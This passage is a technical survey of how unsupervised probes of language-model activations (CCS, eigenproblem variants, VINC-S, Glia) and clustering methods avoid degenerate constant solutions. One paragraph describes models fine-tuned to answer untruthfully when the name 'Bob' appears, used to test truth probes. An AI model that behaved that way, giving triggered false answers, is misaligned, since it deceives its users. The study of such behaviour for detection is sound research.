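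This supports the claim that the penalty moves probes towards high-variance directions. It is weaker evidence that the consistency loss moves them away from those directions, since a random direction would also have little weight in the leading components.

### Relative contrast consistency

High variance is only an indirect sign of a useful direction, and the penalty favours it even when the contrast between true and false is less prominent. Schouten and Bloem propose that the sum of the two scores in a pair should instead be small relative to the scores themselves. They call this relative contrast consistency. If $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" statements for question $i$, one way to measure it is

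$$R = \frac{\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2}{\sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big]}$$

The ratio is 0 if the scores in every pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are equal. A lower ratio is better. In the example, direction A has a ratio of 2 and direction B has a ratio of 0.08. Shrinking the weights doesn't lower the ratio, because it reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

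The best direction is the solution of an eigenproblem. Let $C$ be the matrix with one row for each question, containing the sum of the two centred activation vectors, and let $X$ be the matrix with one row for every statement. The problem is then

$$C^\top C\,\theta = \lambda\, X^\top X\,\theta$$

Each solution is a direction $\theta$ and its eigenvalue $\lambda$, which equals the ratio $R$ for that direction. The probe uses the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. Directions with no variance have to be removed first, because they make both sums in the ratio 0.

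Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that subtracts the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing by it. The squares cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 - \sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big] = 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

The probe uses the direction of length 1 that minimizes this sum. The sum is strongly negative when the scores in each pair are large and opposite, and 0 for a direction without variance. The probe therefore avoids a constant output of 0.5 whenever some direction gives a negative sum, and it needs no separate confidence penalty. Unlike the ratio, the difference still favors high variance. Multiplying the activations along a direction by ten would multiply the difference by a hundred.

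*Truth-value judgment in language models* introduced a closely related objective, contrast-consistent reflection. It looks for a plane across which the activations of the "Yes" and "No" statements are mirror images. If the method measures errors by squared distance, it finds the same direction as the difference version.

### Principal components as a comparison

The simpler method of Burns and colleagues, which uses the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, tests whether high variance is enough. With centred activations it maximises

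$$\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2 = \sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big] - 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

Emmons (2023) interprets the squares as a form of confidence and the products as a form of consistency in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, crediting Nora Belrose with the decomposition. The principal-component method therefore contains counterparts of both CCS losses, while the difference version of the eigenproblem keeps only the products. A direction with very large scores can rank first under the principal-component method even if the scores in each pair are unrelated, but such a direction has no advantage under the difference version.

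The two methods gave similar results for most datasets on the answer token, but sometimes differed sharply on the full stop that follows it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes trained on the full stop.

| Dataset | CCS, median of 30 starts | CCS, lowest to highest | Principal component | Eigenproblem, difference | Eigenproblem, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 92–92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
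| Translations | 99 | 99–99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB | 88 | 87–89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 93 | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85 | 81–93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 47 | 47–52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 57 | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

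The first principal component, which is the direction with the most variance, was close to chance on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews. The second component classified the cities with 97% accuracy and the Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified the comparisons with 94%. CCS and both eigenproblems still found a good direction in these cases, so high variance alone can't explain why CCS works.

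The two versions of the eigenproblem performed about equally well, so the difference version's remaining preference for high variance did little harm on these datasets. Neither version was consistently more accurate than a typical CCS probe. The eigenproblem has no random start, which helps most on EntailmentBank, where CCS accuracy ranged from 48 to 94%. On COPA and RTE, no method did much better than chance.

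The eigenvalues also help explain unstable results. On the answer token of the Amazon reviews, the leading eigenvalue of the difference version was well separated from the others, which suggests a single main contrast. The eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. On COPA, the leading direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, but identifying it as the better direction required labels.

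Burns and colleagues found only a small gap between CCS and the principal-component method, which Emmons takes as evidence that contrast pairs matter more than the choice of loss. A variant that looks for a direction in which the differences form two clusters came about as close to CCS. The results on the full stop show that whether the methods perform similarly depends on which token supplies the activations. Burns and colleagues used the last token of each statement, which in their prompts was part of the answer. Emmons also suggests that the constant $b$, which the other methods lack, may explain the small lead of CCS. Any such effect could only be indirect, because $b$ cancels when CCS compares the two statements in a pair.

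### How much weight should each goal have?

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one that has an adjustable balance between the two goals:

$$L = \lambda \times \text{mean of } (s^+ + s^-)^2 - (1-\lambda) \times \text{mean of } (s^+ - s^-)^2$$

The weight vector has length 1. The researcher chooses a value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1; this $\lambda$ is not an eigenvalue. At $\lambda = 0$ the loss gives the principal-component method, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives the difference version of the eigenproblem.

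For every model and dataset, the directions most similar to those of CCS came from a $\lambda$ between 0.90 and 0.99, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63. By comparison, CCS directions from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another, and the principal-component directions had a similarity of 0.17 with CCS. CCS thus behaves as if it gave much more weight to keeping the sums small than to pushing the scores apart.

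This is compatible with Schouten and Bloem's account. A direction with almost no variance has a loss near 0, so another direction can have a lower loss only if its loss is negative. At $\lambda = 0.98$ this requires the mean squared sum to be less than about a fiftieth of the mean squared difference. Even a small weight on separation therefore makes the loss a strict test of relative consistency.

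The most accurate $\lambda$ varied widely between datasets and was often close to 0 or 1. Over five datasets and four sets of activations, CCS averaged 71% accuracy, the principal-component method 73%, and the adjustable loss 76% when Fry and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for accuracy. That choice requires labels, so the 76% isn't an unsupervised result. The principal-component method beat CCS by 86% to 77% on DeBERTa, but CCS was ahead by 83% to 75% on activations from the decoder of UnifiedQA, the part that generates the answer.

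Fry and colleagues also found that a probe's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, CCS was more confident with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder than with those from its decoder, where the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5. Yet its accuracy was 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder. Confidence during training may help to select a direction, but high confidence after training doesn't mean the direction is good.

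*VINC-S* (2024), a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, adjusted the weights on variance and consistency separately. The researchers used 12 language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They measured the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

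The variance term helped, while the consistency term hurt on average across all layers. With one style of prompt, the best settings reached 0.648, and all of them included variance and excluded consistency between opposite answers. An equal mix of variance and consistency, which is the principal-component method, reached 0.611. This conflicts with the idea that consistency is what ultimately matters, though the test measured whether a probe carries over to untruthful contexts, which is harder than classifying more of the same data. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

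### A probe that is always consistent

Glia, the method in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, does without a consistency loss. A small neural network gives each statement a score, and the softmax function converts the two scores in a pair into probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. These add up to 1 whatever the network does. The network can still give both statements the same score, which makes $p$ equal to 0.5, so Glia needs a confidence penalty:

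$$L_{\text{constraint}} = \min(p,\ 1-p)^{\beta}$$

CCS uses an exponent of 2, and Glia uses $\beta = 0.3$. With an exponent of 2, the penalty at $p = 0.1$ is only 4% of its value at $p = 0.5$. With 0.3 it is still 62%, so making a fairly confident prediction certain reduces the penalty much more. Glia also adds a term that rewards high entropy, which counteracts this pressure toward certainty. The term uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes the usual Shannon entropy as a special case.

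The paper presents the entropy term as protection against probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. At the published weights, 1 for entropy and 10 for the penalty, the term looks too weak for this if it applies to each question separately. The combined loss is 7.4 at $p = 0.5$, 4.6 at $p = 0.1$ and 0 at $p = 0$, so it is still lowest at full certainty. Such a term also can't prevent the probe from answering "Yes" to every question, because it has the same value for a confident "Yes" as for an equally confident "No".

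One of the paper's ablations shows how well a confidence penalty works alone. The researchers replaced Glia's loss with the CCS loss and kept everything else, including the softmax. The softmax makes the consistency loss always 0, so only the squared confidence penalty remains. On CUAD, a set of 38 tasks about legal contracts, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 93.4 to 92.1 with the language model Mistral-7B. With Llama-3-8B it fell from 80.1 to 69.6, so the form of the loss can matter a good deal. The ablation changed the exponent and the entropy term together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference. The researchers also used labels to decide which of the probe's two groups meant "Yes", and they trained and tested on the same examples.

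Even with the penalty, some Glia probes collapsed to 0.5 for every statement when the researchers used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, inside the network. They didn't see this with smooth functions. This is likely because a ReLU unit with only negative inputs outputs 0 for every statement, and small changes to its weights don't affect that output. Training changes the weights in small steps, so the penalty may be unable to move the probe even at its maximum.

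## How do clustering methods avoid putting every point in one cluster?

Mutual-information clustering gives equal weight to a confidence penalty and a balance term, so every constant output gets the worst possible score. Maximum margin clustering looks for the widest gap between two clusters. If every point is in one cluster, nothing limits the gap, so this method needs a separate rule about how uneven the clusters may be. If the rule is loose, the method may put one stray point in its own cluster and all the other points in the second.

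In both cases the points' features are fixed, and training only sets the boundaries between clusters. Methods that train an encoder at the same time can collapse in additional ways.

### Every constant has zero mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ points at random and then draws a class using the classifier's probabilities for that point, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for point $i$. Point $i$ and class $k$ come up together with probability $p_{ik}/N$. If the class had nothing to do with the point, this would be $\bar p_k/N$, where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over all points. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

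$$I = \sum_{i,k} \frac{p_{ik}}{N} \log \frac{p_{ik}}{\bar p_k}$$

Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

$$I = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,k} p_{ik}\log p_{ik} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

In 1991, Bridle, Heading and MacKay maximised the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs.

If the output is constant, $p_{ik}$ equals $\bar p_k$ for every point, so every ratio is 1 and $I = 0$. Mutual information is never negative, so 0 is its minimum. Every constant output therefore has the lowest possible mutual information, whether it spreads probability evenly across the classes, puts it all on one class, or falls somewhere in between. The maximum for $K$ classes is $\log K$, which requires fully confident predictions and equal use of the classes.

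A bad score doesn't by itself move training away from a constant, because the slope there is zero. For two classes, let $z_i$ be the score of point $i$, $p_i$ its probability of class A, and $\bar z$ the score that corresponds to the average probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N}\, p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

Training pushes each score away from $\bar z$. At a constant all the scores equal $\bar z$, and nothing moves.

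When outputs differ between points, the balance term can push the points into different classes. Suppose two points have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for class A. Their scores are 2.20 and 1.39, and their average probability of 0.85 corresponds to a score of 1.73. Maximising mutual information raises the first score, which is above 1.73, and lowers the second, which is below it, so the points move into different classes. A confidence penalty alone would push both scores further above 0, and both points would end up in class A.

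Mutual information is very flat around constant outputs. If half of the outputs are 0.51 and the other half are 0.49, it is 0.0002, compared with a maximum of 0.693. It is also flat near the constant output that puts every point in one class, because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrinks towards zero there.

If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at 0, its output stays constant during training, so it needs a random start. When the weights are small, mutual information is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar p(1-\bar p)$ times the variance of the scores. It therefore rises fastest along the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most. Early training thus favours directions of high variance, much as the confidence penalty does in a probe, although the final boundary can be different. Unlike mutual information, which is flat at a constant output, the CCS loss slopes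 downwards there.

### Flexible classifiers can reach the maximum without finding clusters

Mutual information reaches its maximum of $\log K$ for any confident and even split, wherever the boundaries lie. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (Ohl, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with data from two bell-shaped groups of equal size. A boundary in the wrong place gets the same mutual information as the natural one if both are sharp and divide the data evenly. The objective doesn't require nearby points to share a cluster.

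A linear classifier can split four points at −2, −1, 1 and 2 evenly in only one way, with −2 and −1 in one cluster and 1 and 2 in the other, because it has a single boundary. A more flexible classifier can also group −2 with 1, or −2 with 2. All three splits have a mutual information of 0.693 nats, so maximizing mutual information does not determine which one the flexible classifier learns.

One remedy is to limit the classifier. Krause, Perona and Gomes did this in 2010 with Regularized Information Maximization. Neal, McNicholas and White (2026), in *Turtle Shell Clustering*, describe its objective as

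$$F = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i) - R$$

where $R$ penalises the weights of the classifier. Large weights allow sharp boundaries, so a boundary has to raise the mutual information enough to pay for itself. This also matters when the number of clusters is open, because $\log K$ grows with $K$. As Neal and colleagues note, mutual information has its maximum when every point forms its own cluster. For the four points that maximum is $\log 4$, or 1.386, twice the value of the best split into two.

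Ohl and colleagues change the objective itself. They start from an equivalent formula for mutual information, which compares the distribution of points in each cluster with the distribution of all points:

$$I = \sum_k \bar p_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid k)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, but it does not depend on how far apart the points are. Ohl and colleagues replace it with other measures, some of which use distances, and call the family GEMINI. One version draws two clusters with probability proportional to their sizes and measures the distance between them. In the simplest form, this is the distance between the clusters' means.

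| Clusters | Mutual information | GEMINI with distance between means |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1 and 1, 2 | 0.693 | 1.5 |
| −2, 1 and −1, 2 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −2, 2 and −1, 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 |

The GEMINI score identifies the natural split without any limit on the classifier. It gives the constant classifier the lowest score, 0, because a cluster that contains everything has the same distribution as the data. The scores depend on the choice of distance. The distance used here also gives the third split 0, because both of its clusters have their mean at 0.

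### Maximum margin clustering

Xu, Neufeld and colleagues (2004), in *Maximum Margin Clustering*, approach the problem from the support vector machine, a standard method for classification with labels. Each point $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of −1 or +1, and the machine looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that solve

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

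The constraints require every score to have the right sign and a size of at least 1. The score is 0 at the boundary and changes by $\|w\|$ for each unit of distance from it, so a point with a score of 1 lies at a distance of $1/\|w\|$. Minimizing $\|w\|$ therefore maximizes the margin.

In clustering the labels are unknown, so the method also minimises over them, choosing the labelling that gives the widest margin. This allows a trivial solution that gives every point the label +1 and sets $w = 0$ and $b = 1$. Every score is then 1, all the constraints hold, and the objective is 0, the lowest possible value. The boundary moves away from the data without limit as the weights shrink, and disappears when they reach zero, so this solution puts every point in one class with an infinite margin.

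The remedy is a limit on the sum of the labels:

$$-\ell \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \le \ell$$

If all $N$ labels are equal, their sum is $N$ or $-N$, so limiting the sum's absolute value to any $\ell$ smaller than $N$ prevents all points from going into one cluster. This constraint acts as a balance term, but it counts hard assignments instead of averaging probabilities.

Even when a few labels are available, a method can put all the unlabelled points into one class, as Li, Tsang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Convex and Scalable Weakly Labeled SVMs*. To prevent this, they use a constraint that Joachims introduced in 1999, which requires the unlabelled points to have the same class proportions as the labelled ones.

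### One stray point can replace the constant

For the points −2, −1, 1 and 2, a boundary at 0 has a margin of 1, the distance to the nearest points, so the weight is 1 and the objective is 0.5. If −2 forms its own cluster, the boundary is at −1.5 and the margin is 0.5, so the weight is 2 and the objective is 2. The table also shows the objective for each split after the leftmost point moves from −2 to −10.

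| Clusters | Size of the sum of labels | Cost with leftmost point at −2 | Cost with leftmost point at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leftmost point alone | 2 | 2 | 0.025 |
| All in one cluster | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the original points, any limit below 4 gives the balanced split. With the outlier at −10, a limit of 2 or 3 gives a cluster containing only the outlier. The gap from −10 to −1 is 9 units, so the margin is 4.5, the weight is 0.222 and the cost is about 0.025. Only a limit below 2 forces the balanced split. A limit of 2 or 3 excludes the constant output but still allows a solution that is nearly as useless, with three of the four points in one cluster.

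*On the Furthest Hyperplane Problem and Maximal Margin Clustering* (Karnin, Liberty and colleagues, 2011) requires only that each cluster contain at least one point. This keeps the margin finite but still allows a cluster made up of a single outlier. *Maximum Margin Clustering for State Decomposition of Metastable Systems* (Wu, 2015) gives each cluster a minimum share $\varepsilon$ of the data. Wu emphasises that even a tiny positive minimum is completely different from a minimum of zero, which would put the best boundary infinitely far from the data. Any positive value forces the boundary to pass through the data. In his numerical experience, values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.1 led to similar clusters.

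Wu also recommends the constraint as protection against isolated outliers, but how well it protects against them depends on the number of points. With 1,000 points, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 requires only one point per cluster, so a single outlier can still form its own cluster. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 requires 100 points per cluster, which excludes small groups of outliers but also any real cluster of fewer than 100 points. Choosing $\varepsilon$ therefore requires some knowledge of how uneven the real classes are.

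Wu applies the method to metastable systems, such as molecules with several stable shapes, which stay in one state for a long time and then switch quickly to another. The method requires successive observations to have the same label, a form of consistency. Putting every observation in one class meets this requirement perfectly, so the method still needs the balance constraint. However, consistency over time should make it harder to put a brief excursion in a class of its own, because the observations just before and after it lie on the other side of the gap.

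Centring the data also prevents a classifier with no $b$ from putting every point in one class, by the same argument as in CCS. It has the same weakness too. The points −10, −1, 1 and 2 have a mean of −2, so if they are only centred, the only possible boundary on the line is at −2, which separates the outlier −10 from the other three points.

### Balanced labels don't guarantee a balanced classifier

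Most real data have no clean gap, so practical versions allow points to violate the margin at a price. They minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\big)$$

where $C$ sets the price of a violation. The limit still applies to the labels $y_i$, which are now targets that the classifier may miss.

If $C$ is very small, the classifier can get half the labels wrong without increasing the objective. Take the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 with the labels −1, −1, +1 and +1, and set $C$ to 0.01. The best weight is 0.06, and every point violates the margin. Raising the bias $b$ increases the violations of the two negative points and reduces those of the two positive points by the same amount, so the objective is 0.038 for any $b$ between −0.88 and 0.88. At $b = 0$ the four scores have the right signs. At $b = 0.5$ they run from 0.38 to 0.62, so the classifier puts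 all four points in the positive class. Because the constraint controls the labels and not the predictions, anyone who uses the trained classifier should count both.

### Searching for the labels

Finding the best boundary is hard even on clean data. There are $2^N$ ways to assign two labels to $N$ points, though a linear boundary can't produce all of them in a low-dimensional space. Karnin and colleagues show that the best boundary lies midway between two points on opposite sides, which reduces the task to at most $N(N-1)/2$ problems in which the boundary passes through a known point. They prove that each of these problems is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

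The boundary through the origin with the largest average squared distance from the data is easy to find, because it is perpendicular to the data's leading singular vector. For centred data, this vector is the first principal component. However, Karnin and colleagues warn that a good average guarantees little for individual points, since a few may lie far from the boundary while all the others lie exactly on it. A classifier with such a boundary would give most points a probability of 0.5.

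Xu and colleagues simplify the problem by replacing the labels with a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij} = y_i y_j$ is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ share a cluster and −1 if they don't. Swapping the cluster names leaves $M$ unchanged, which removes an ambiguity in the labels. They then allow entries between −1 and 1, so that semidefinite programming, a standard method, can find the optimum. If every point is in the same cluster, every entry of $M$ is 1 and each row sums to $N$. According to Li and colleagues, the balance constraint then limits the absolute value of every row sum to at most $\ell$.

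Li and colleagues report that the running time of this approach grows as $N^{6.5}$, or $N^{4.5}$ in faster versions, which is too slow for several thousand points. Their method builds a collection of candidate labellings. To create each one, it computes a number for every point and sorts the points by that number. The lowest $(N-\ell)/2$ points get the label −1, the highest $(N-\ell)/2$ get +1, and those in the middle get the sign of their number. Every candidate therefore satisfies the balance constraint.

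Cheng, Zhang and Schuurmans (2013), in *Convex Relaxations of Bregman Divergence Clustering*, criticise earlier methods based on such matrices because nothing in the underlying model stops it from assigning all points to one cluster. The limit of Xu and colleagues prevents this, but it is an extra constraint whose value the user has to choose. Cheng and colleagues instead give each pair of points in the same cluster an entry of 1 divided by the number of points in that cluster, and all other pairs an entry of 0. The diagonal then adds up to the number of clusters in use, which is 1 when all points are in one cluster and 2 when they are split into two. The diagonal of the original matrix always adds up to $N$. Cheng and colleagues say that this normalisation reduces the problem of uneven clusters.

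### How low entropy leads to a wide margin

Entropy clustering and maximum margin clustering look like separate methods, but Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*, prove a close connection. They consider a linear classifier that minimises

$$\gamma\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of a penalty on the weights, leaving out $b$. The classifier may only choose from a set of allowed labellings, such as those with balanced clusters. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the direction of $w$ approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin among all the allowed labellings.

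This happens because entropy falls very quickly as a score moves away from 0. With a weak penalty, the weights can grow large, and almost all the remaining entropy then comes from the points nearest the boundary. For example, suppose the points are −2, −1, 1 and 2 and the weight is 10. If the boundary is at 0, the two nearest points have scores of −10 and 10, and the total entropy is about 0.001. If the boundary moves to 0.5, the point at 1 has a score of only 5 and contributes an entropy of 0.04 by itself. The total is then about 40 times larger, even though two of the other three points are further from the boundary.

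Zhang and Boykov's proof reuses an existing theorem about logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier on labels. They begin with $-\log\max(p, 1-p)$, a relative of Shannon entropy that equals the logistic regression loss when the target is the class the classifier already rates more likely. Both losses depend only on a point's distance from the boundary and the size of the weights, so the argument for known labels also works for unknown ones. The argument extends to Shannon entropy and the whole Rényi family of order above 0, because all of these entropies shrink exponentially as scores grow. A confidence penalty of the form $\min(p, 1-p)^2$ also shrinks exponentially, so the argument should apply to it too.

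Zhang and Boykov point out that, without a restriction on the labellings, the classifier can put everything in one cluster, so the theorem doesn't show that confidence prevents collapse. The restriction serves the same purpose as the limit on the sum of the labels and has the same weakness with outliers. For example, if the allowed set includes three-to-one splits of −10, −1, 1 and 2, a classifier with low entropy and a very small weight penalty will put −10 in its own cluster.

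Full mutual-information clustering replaces the restriction with a balance term in the loss. This weakens the guarantee, which now holds only if the solution is fully balanced, with no balance traded for confidence. The outlier example shows how much the weight penalty can matter. The table gives the lowest value of $\gamma w^2$ minus the mutual information for each arrangement, to two decimal places.

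| Weight penalty $\gamma$ | Two points each | Outlier alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.56 |
| 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.52 |

A lower value is better. With the weak penalty, the balanced split is better because its mutual information can approach 0.693, while that of the outlier split can't exceed 0.562. With the strong penalty, the outlier split is better because isolating the outlier takes only a small weight, while separating −1 from 1 takes a large one. The resulting reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss of balance.

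The theorem also requires the weight penalty. Many training programs shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which has a similar effect. But Zhang and Boykov caution that this often shrinks $b$ too and may have the wrong strength, so it may not meet the theorem's conditions. The support vector machine's requirement on $\gamma$ is less strict, since it finds the widest margin for every $\gamma$ below some threshold and not only in the limit.

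### Why this isn't K-means

K-means clustering places $K$ centres and assigns each point to the nearest one to minimise the squared distances. Jabi and colleagues claimed in 2019 that maximising mutual information with a penalty on squared weights can be equivalent to a soft version of K-means, and Ohl and colleagues repeat the claim. Zhang and Boykov disprove it for linear classifiers.

They find that the proof of equivalence mistakenly leaves out the softmax denominator, the term that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without it, the logarithm of a class probability is the class's score, which is linear in the features. Adding the squared weights and the squared features then produces a squared distance, as in K-means. This derivation fails when the denominator is restored.

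K-means and entropy clustering can split the same 12 points differently. In this example, the points lie in two horizontal rows, at heights −1.5 and 1.5, with points at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 in each row. Separating the rows gives a margin of 1.5, while separating left from right gives a margin of 1. The left-right split is better under k-means because its squared distances add up to 59, compared with 140 for the rows. Entropy clustering with a small enough weight penalty separates the rows, as the theorem predicts for balanced clusters. Which split is right depends on the groups someone is looking for. Zhang and Boykov say the two methods agree when the clusters are round and bell-shaped.

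### A balance term that rules out empty clusters

The usual balance term gives only a finite penalty for leaving a cluster empty. Apart from a constant, it equals the divergence of the average output $\bar p$ from an even distribution $u$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(\bar p)$$

With ten clusters, leaving one empty and using the other nine equally costs $\log 10 - \log 9$, or 0.105, which a gain in confidence can easily outweigh. Zhang and Boykov reverse the order of the two distributions:

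$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,\bar p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log \bar p_k$$

If any $\bar p_k$ is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the penalty is infinite. They call this strong fairness. The table compares the two terms for two clusters.

| Share of the smaller cluster | Usual balance term | Strong fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.685 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 0.693 | Infinite |

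The slopes differ even more than the values. Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability of 0.001 for every point, and training adjusts $b$. The usual balance term pulls $b$ upwards with a slope of 0.0069, and the confidence penalty pulls it down with an equal slope. The two cancel in this way at every constant output, so the gradient of mutual information is zero there. Strong fairness pulls $b$ upwards with a slope of 0.499, and the same confidence penalty is too small to cancel it. The undecided constant is still a stationary point, and the classifier must give different outputs for different inputs to leave it.

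Zhang and Boykov's own algorithm estimates pseudo-labels along with the classifier and applies strong fairness to their average. It also reverses the cross-entropy between predictions and pseudo-labels. In the usual order, a pseudo-label of 0.5 pulls the prediction towards 0.5, the undecided constant. In the reversed order, the loss for such a point is 0.693 whatever the prediction, so an uncertain pseudo-label has no influence on training.

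Forbidding empty clusters makes sense when the number of classes is known, but otherwise an empty cluster may be useful information. Some GEMINI objectives leave surplus clusters unused and so select a number of clusters during training, which Ohl and colleagues count as an advantage. Neal and colleagues include in their objective a multiple of $\sum_k \log \tau_k$, where $\tau_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$ in their model. This term has the same form as strong fairness and keeps the clusters from shrinking to nothing. But they also delete clusters whose share of the points falls below a threshold such as 1%, one at a time, and refit the model after each deletion. They later merge similar clusters if this improves a measure of how well separated the clusters are.

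### Margins in probes of language models

Probes can use these ideas because a language model's activations are also fixed features. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, 2023) extends contrast consistency from yes–no questions to rankings. Its probe learns an affine mapping (a weighted sum plus a constant) from activations to a position along a ranking direction. Stoehr reports that the probe outperforms prompting, especially for smaller models, and is less sensitive to prompt design.

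A ranking probe also has a constant solution, in which the weights are 0 and every item gets the same position. Adding a margin term to the loss can prevent this. For two items with positions $s_i$ and $s_j$, the term $\max(0, 1 - |s_i - s_j|)$ is 1 when the positions coincide and 0 once they are at least 1 apart, so it is largest when all items have the same position. Like the confidence penalty in CCS, it favors separation of any kind, so sorting the items by name length could satisfy it as well as sorting them by the intended quality.

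For yes–no questions, a margin version of CCS would be an instance of what Karnin and colleagues call the furthest hyperplane problem, which is margin clustering with a boundary through the origin. Each point is the difference between one question's centred "Yes" and "No" activations, and training would choose the probe that makes the smallest absolute score across questions as large as possible.

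Centring would again rule out answering "Yes" to every question, but not answering "Yes" to all but one. If there are fewer questions than activations per statement, a linear probe can usually produce any division that contains both answers, and the choice between them depends only on the margin. A question with very unusual activations could then end up alone on one side, like the point at −10. The confidence penalty of CCS is less vulnerable to this because it averages over all questions and depends less on the few nearest the boundary.

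## What changes when the features are learned together with the clusters?

When an encoder, the network that turns raw inputs into features, trains together with the clusters, it can map every input onto one cluster centre. The distance between inputs and centres then falls to zero, which is the best possible score. To prevent this, designers have refilled empty clusters, rewarded an even average prediction, and forced clusters to be the same size. Each of these methods can still leave most inputs in a few clusters, often because the average probabilities are balanced when the assignments aren't.

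### Moving every input onto one centre

K-means on fixed features has some protection against using a single cluster. For the points −2, −1, 1 and 2, two centres at −1.5 and 1.5 give a total squared distance of 1, while a single centre at 0 gives 10. An encoder can remove this difference by moving the points. If it multiplies every feature by 0.1, and the centres shrink with the features, the two totals fall to 0.01 and 0.1. If it multiplies them by 0, both totals are 0, so the total no longer favours two clusters over one.

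Mahon and Lukasiewicz write the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta,\,\mu}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f_\theta(x_i),\ \mu_{k_i}\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, and $k_i$ is the cluster assigned to input $i$. If each input goes to its nearest centre, the encoder can reach the minimum by sending all inputs to the same centre. No classifier that works on these features can then tell the inputs apart. Centring, which keeps a linear probe from answering "Yes" to everything, doesn't help here, because centring identical features only turns them all into zeros.

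### DeepCluster: refilling and even sampling

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCluster, an early large-scale method that does not train the encoder on distances. It alternates between running k-means on the current features of all images and training the network to predict each image's cluster as if it were a label. It discards the cluster centres, so training does not reward moving features towards them.

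The procedure can start from an untrained image network because even that network's features are slightly informative. A classifier trained with labels on such features reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1%. DeepCluster is designed to amplify this weak signal.

The method can still collapse in two ways, and Caron and colleagues have a remedy for each. When a cluster becomes empty, they pick a non-empty cluster at random, copy its centre with a small random change, and divide its points between the two centres. This keeps every cluster in use, but the clusters can still differ greatly in size. Suppose 991 of 1,000 images are in one cluster and each of the other nine is in its own cluster. A network that ignores its input and always predicts these proportions has a cross-entropy of only 0.07. Caron and colleagues therefore sample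 images evenly across clusters during training, which is equivalent to weighting each image by the inverse of its cluster's size. The best constant prediction in this example then has a loss of log 10, or 2.30.

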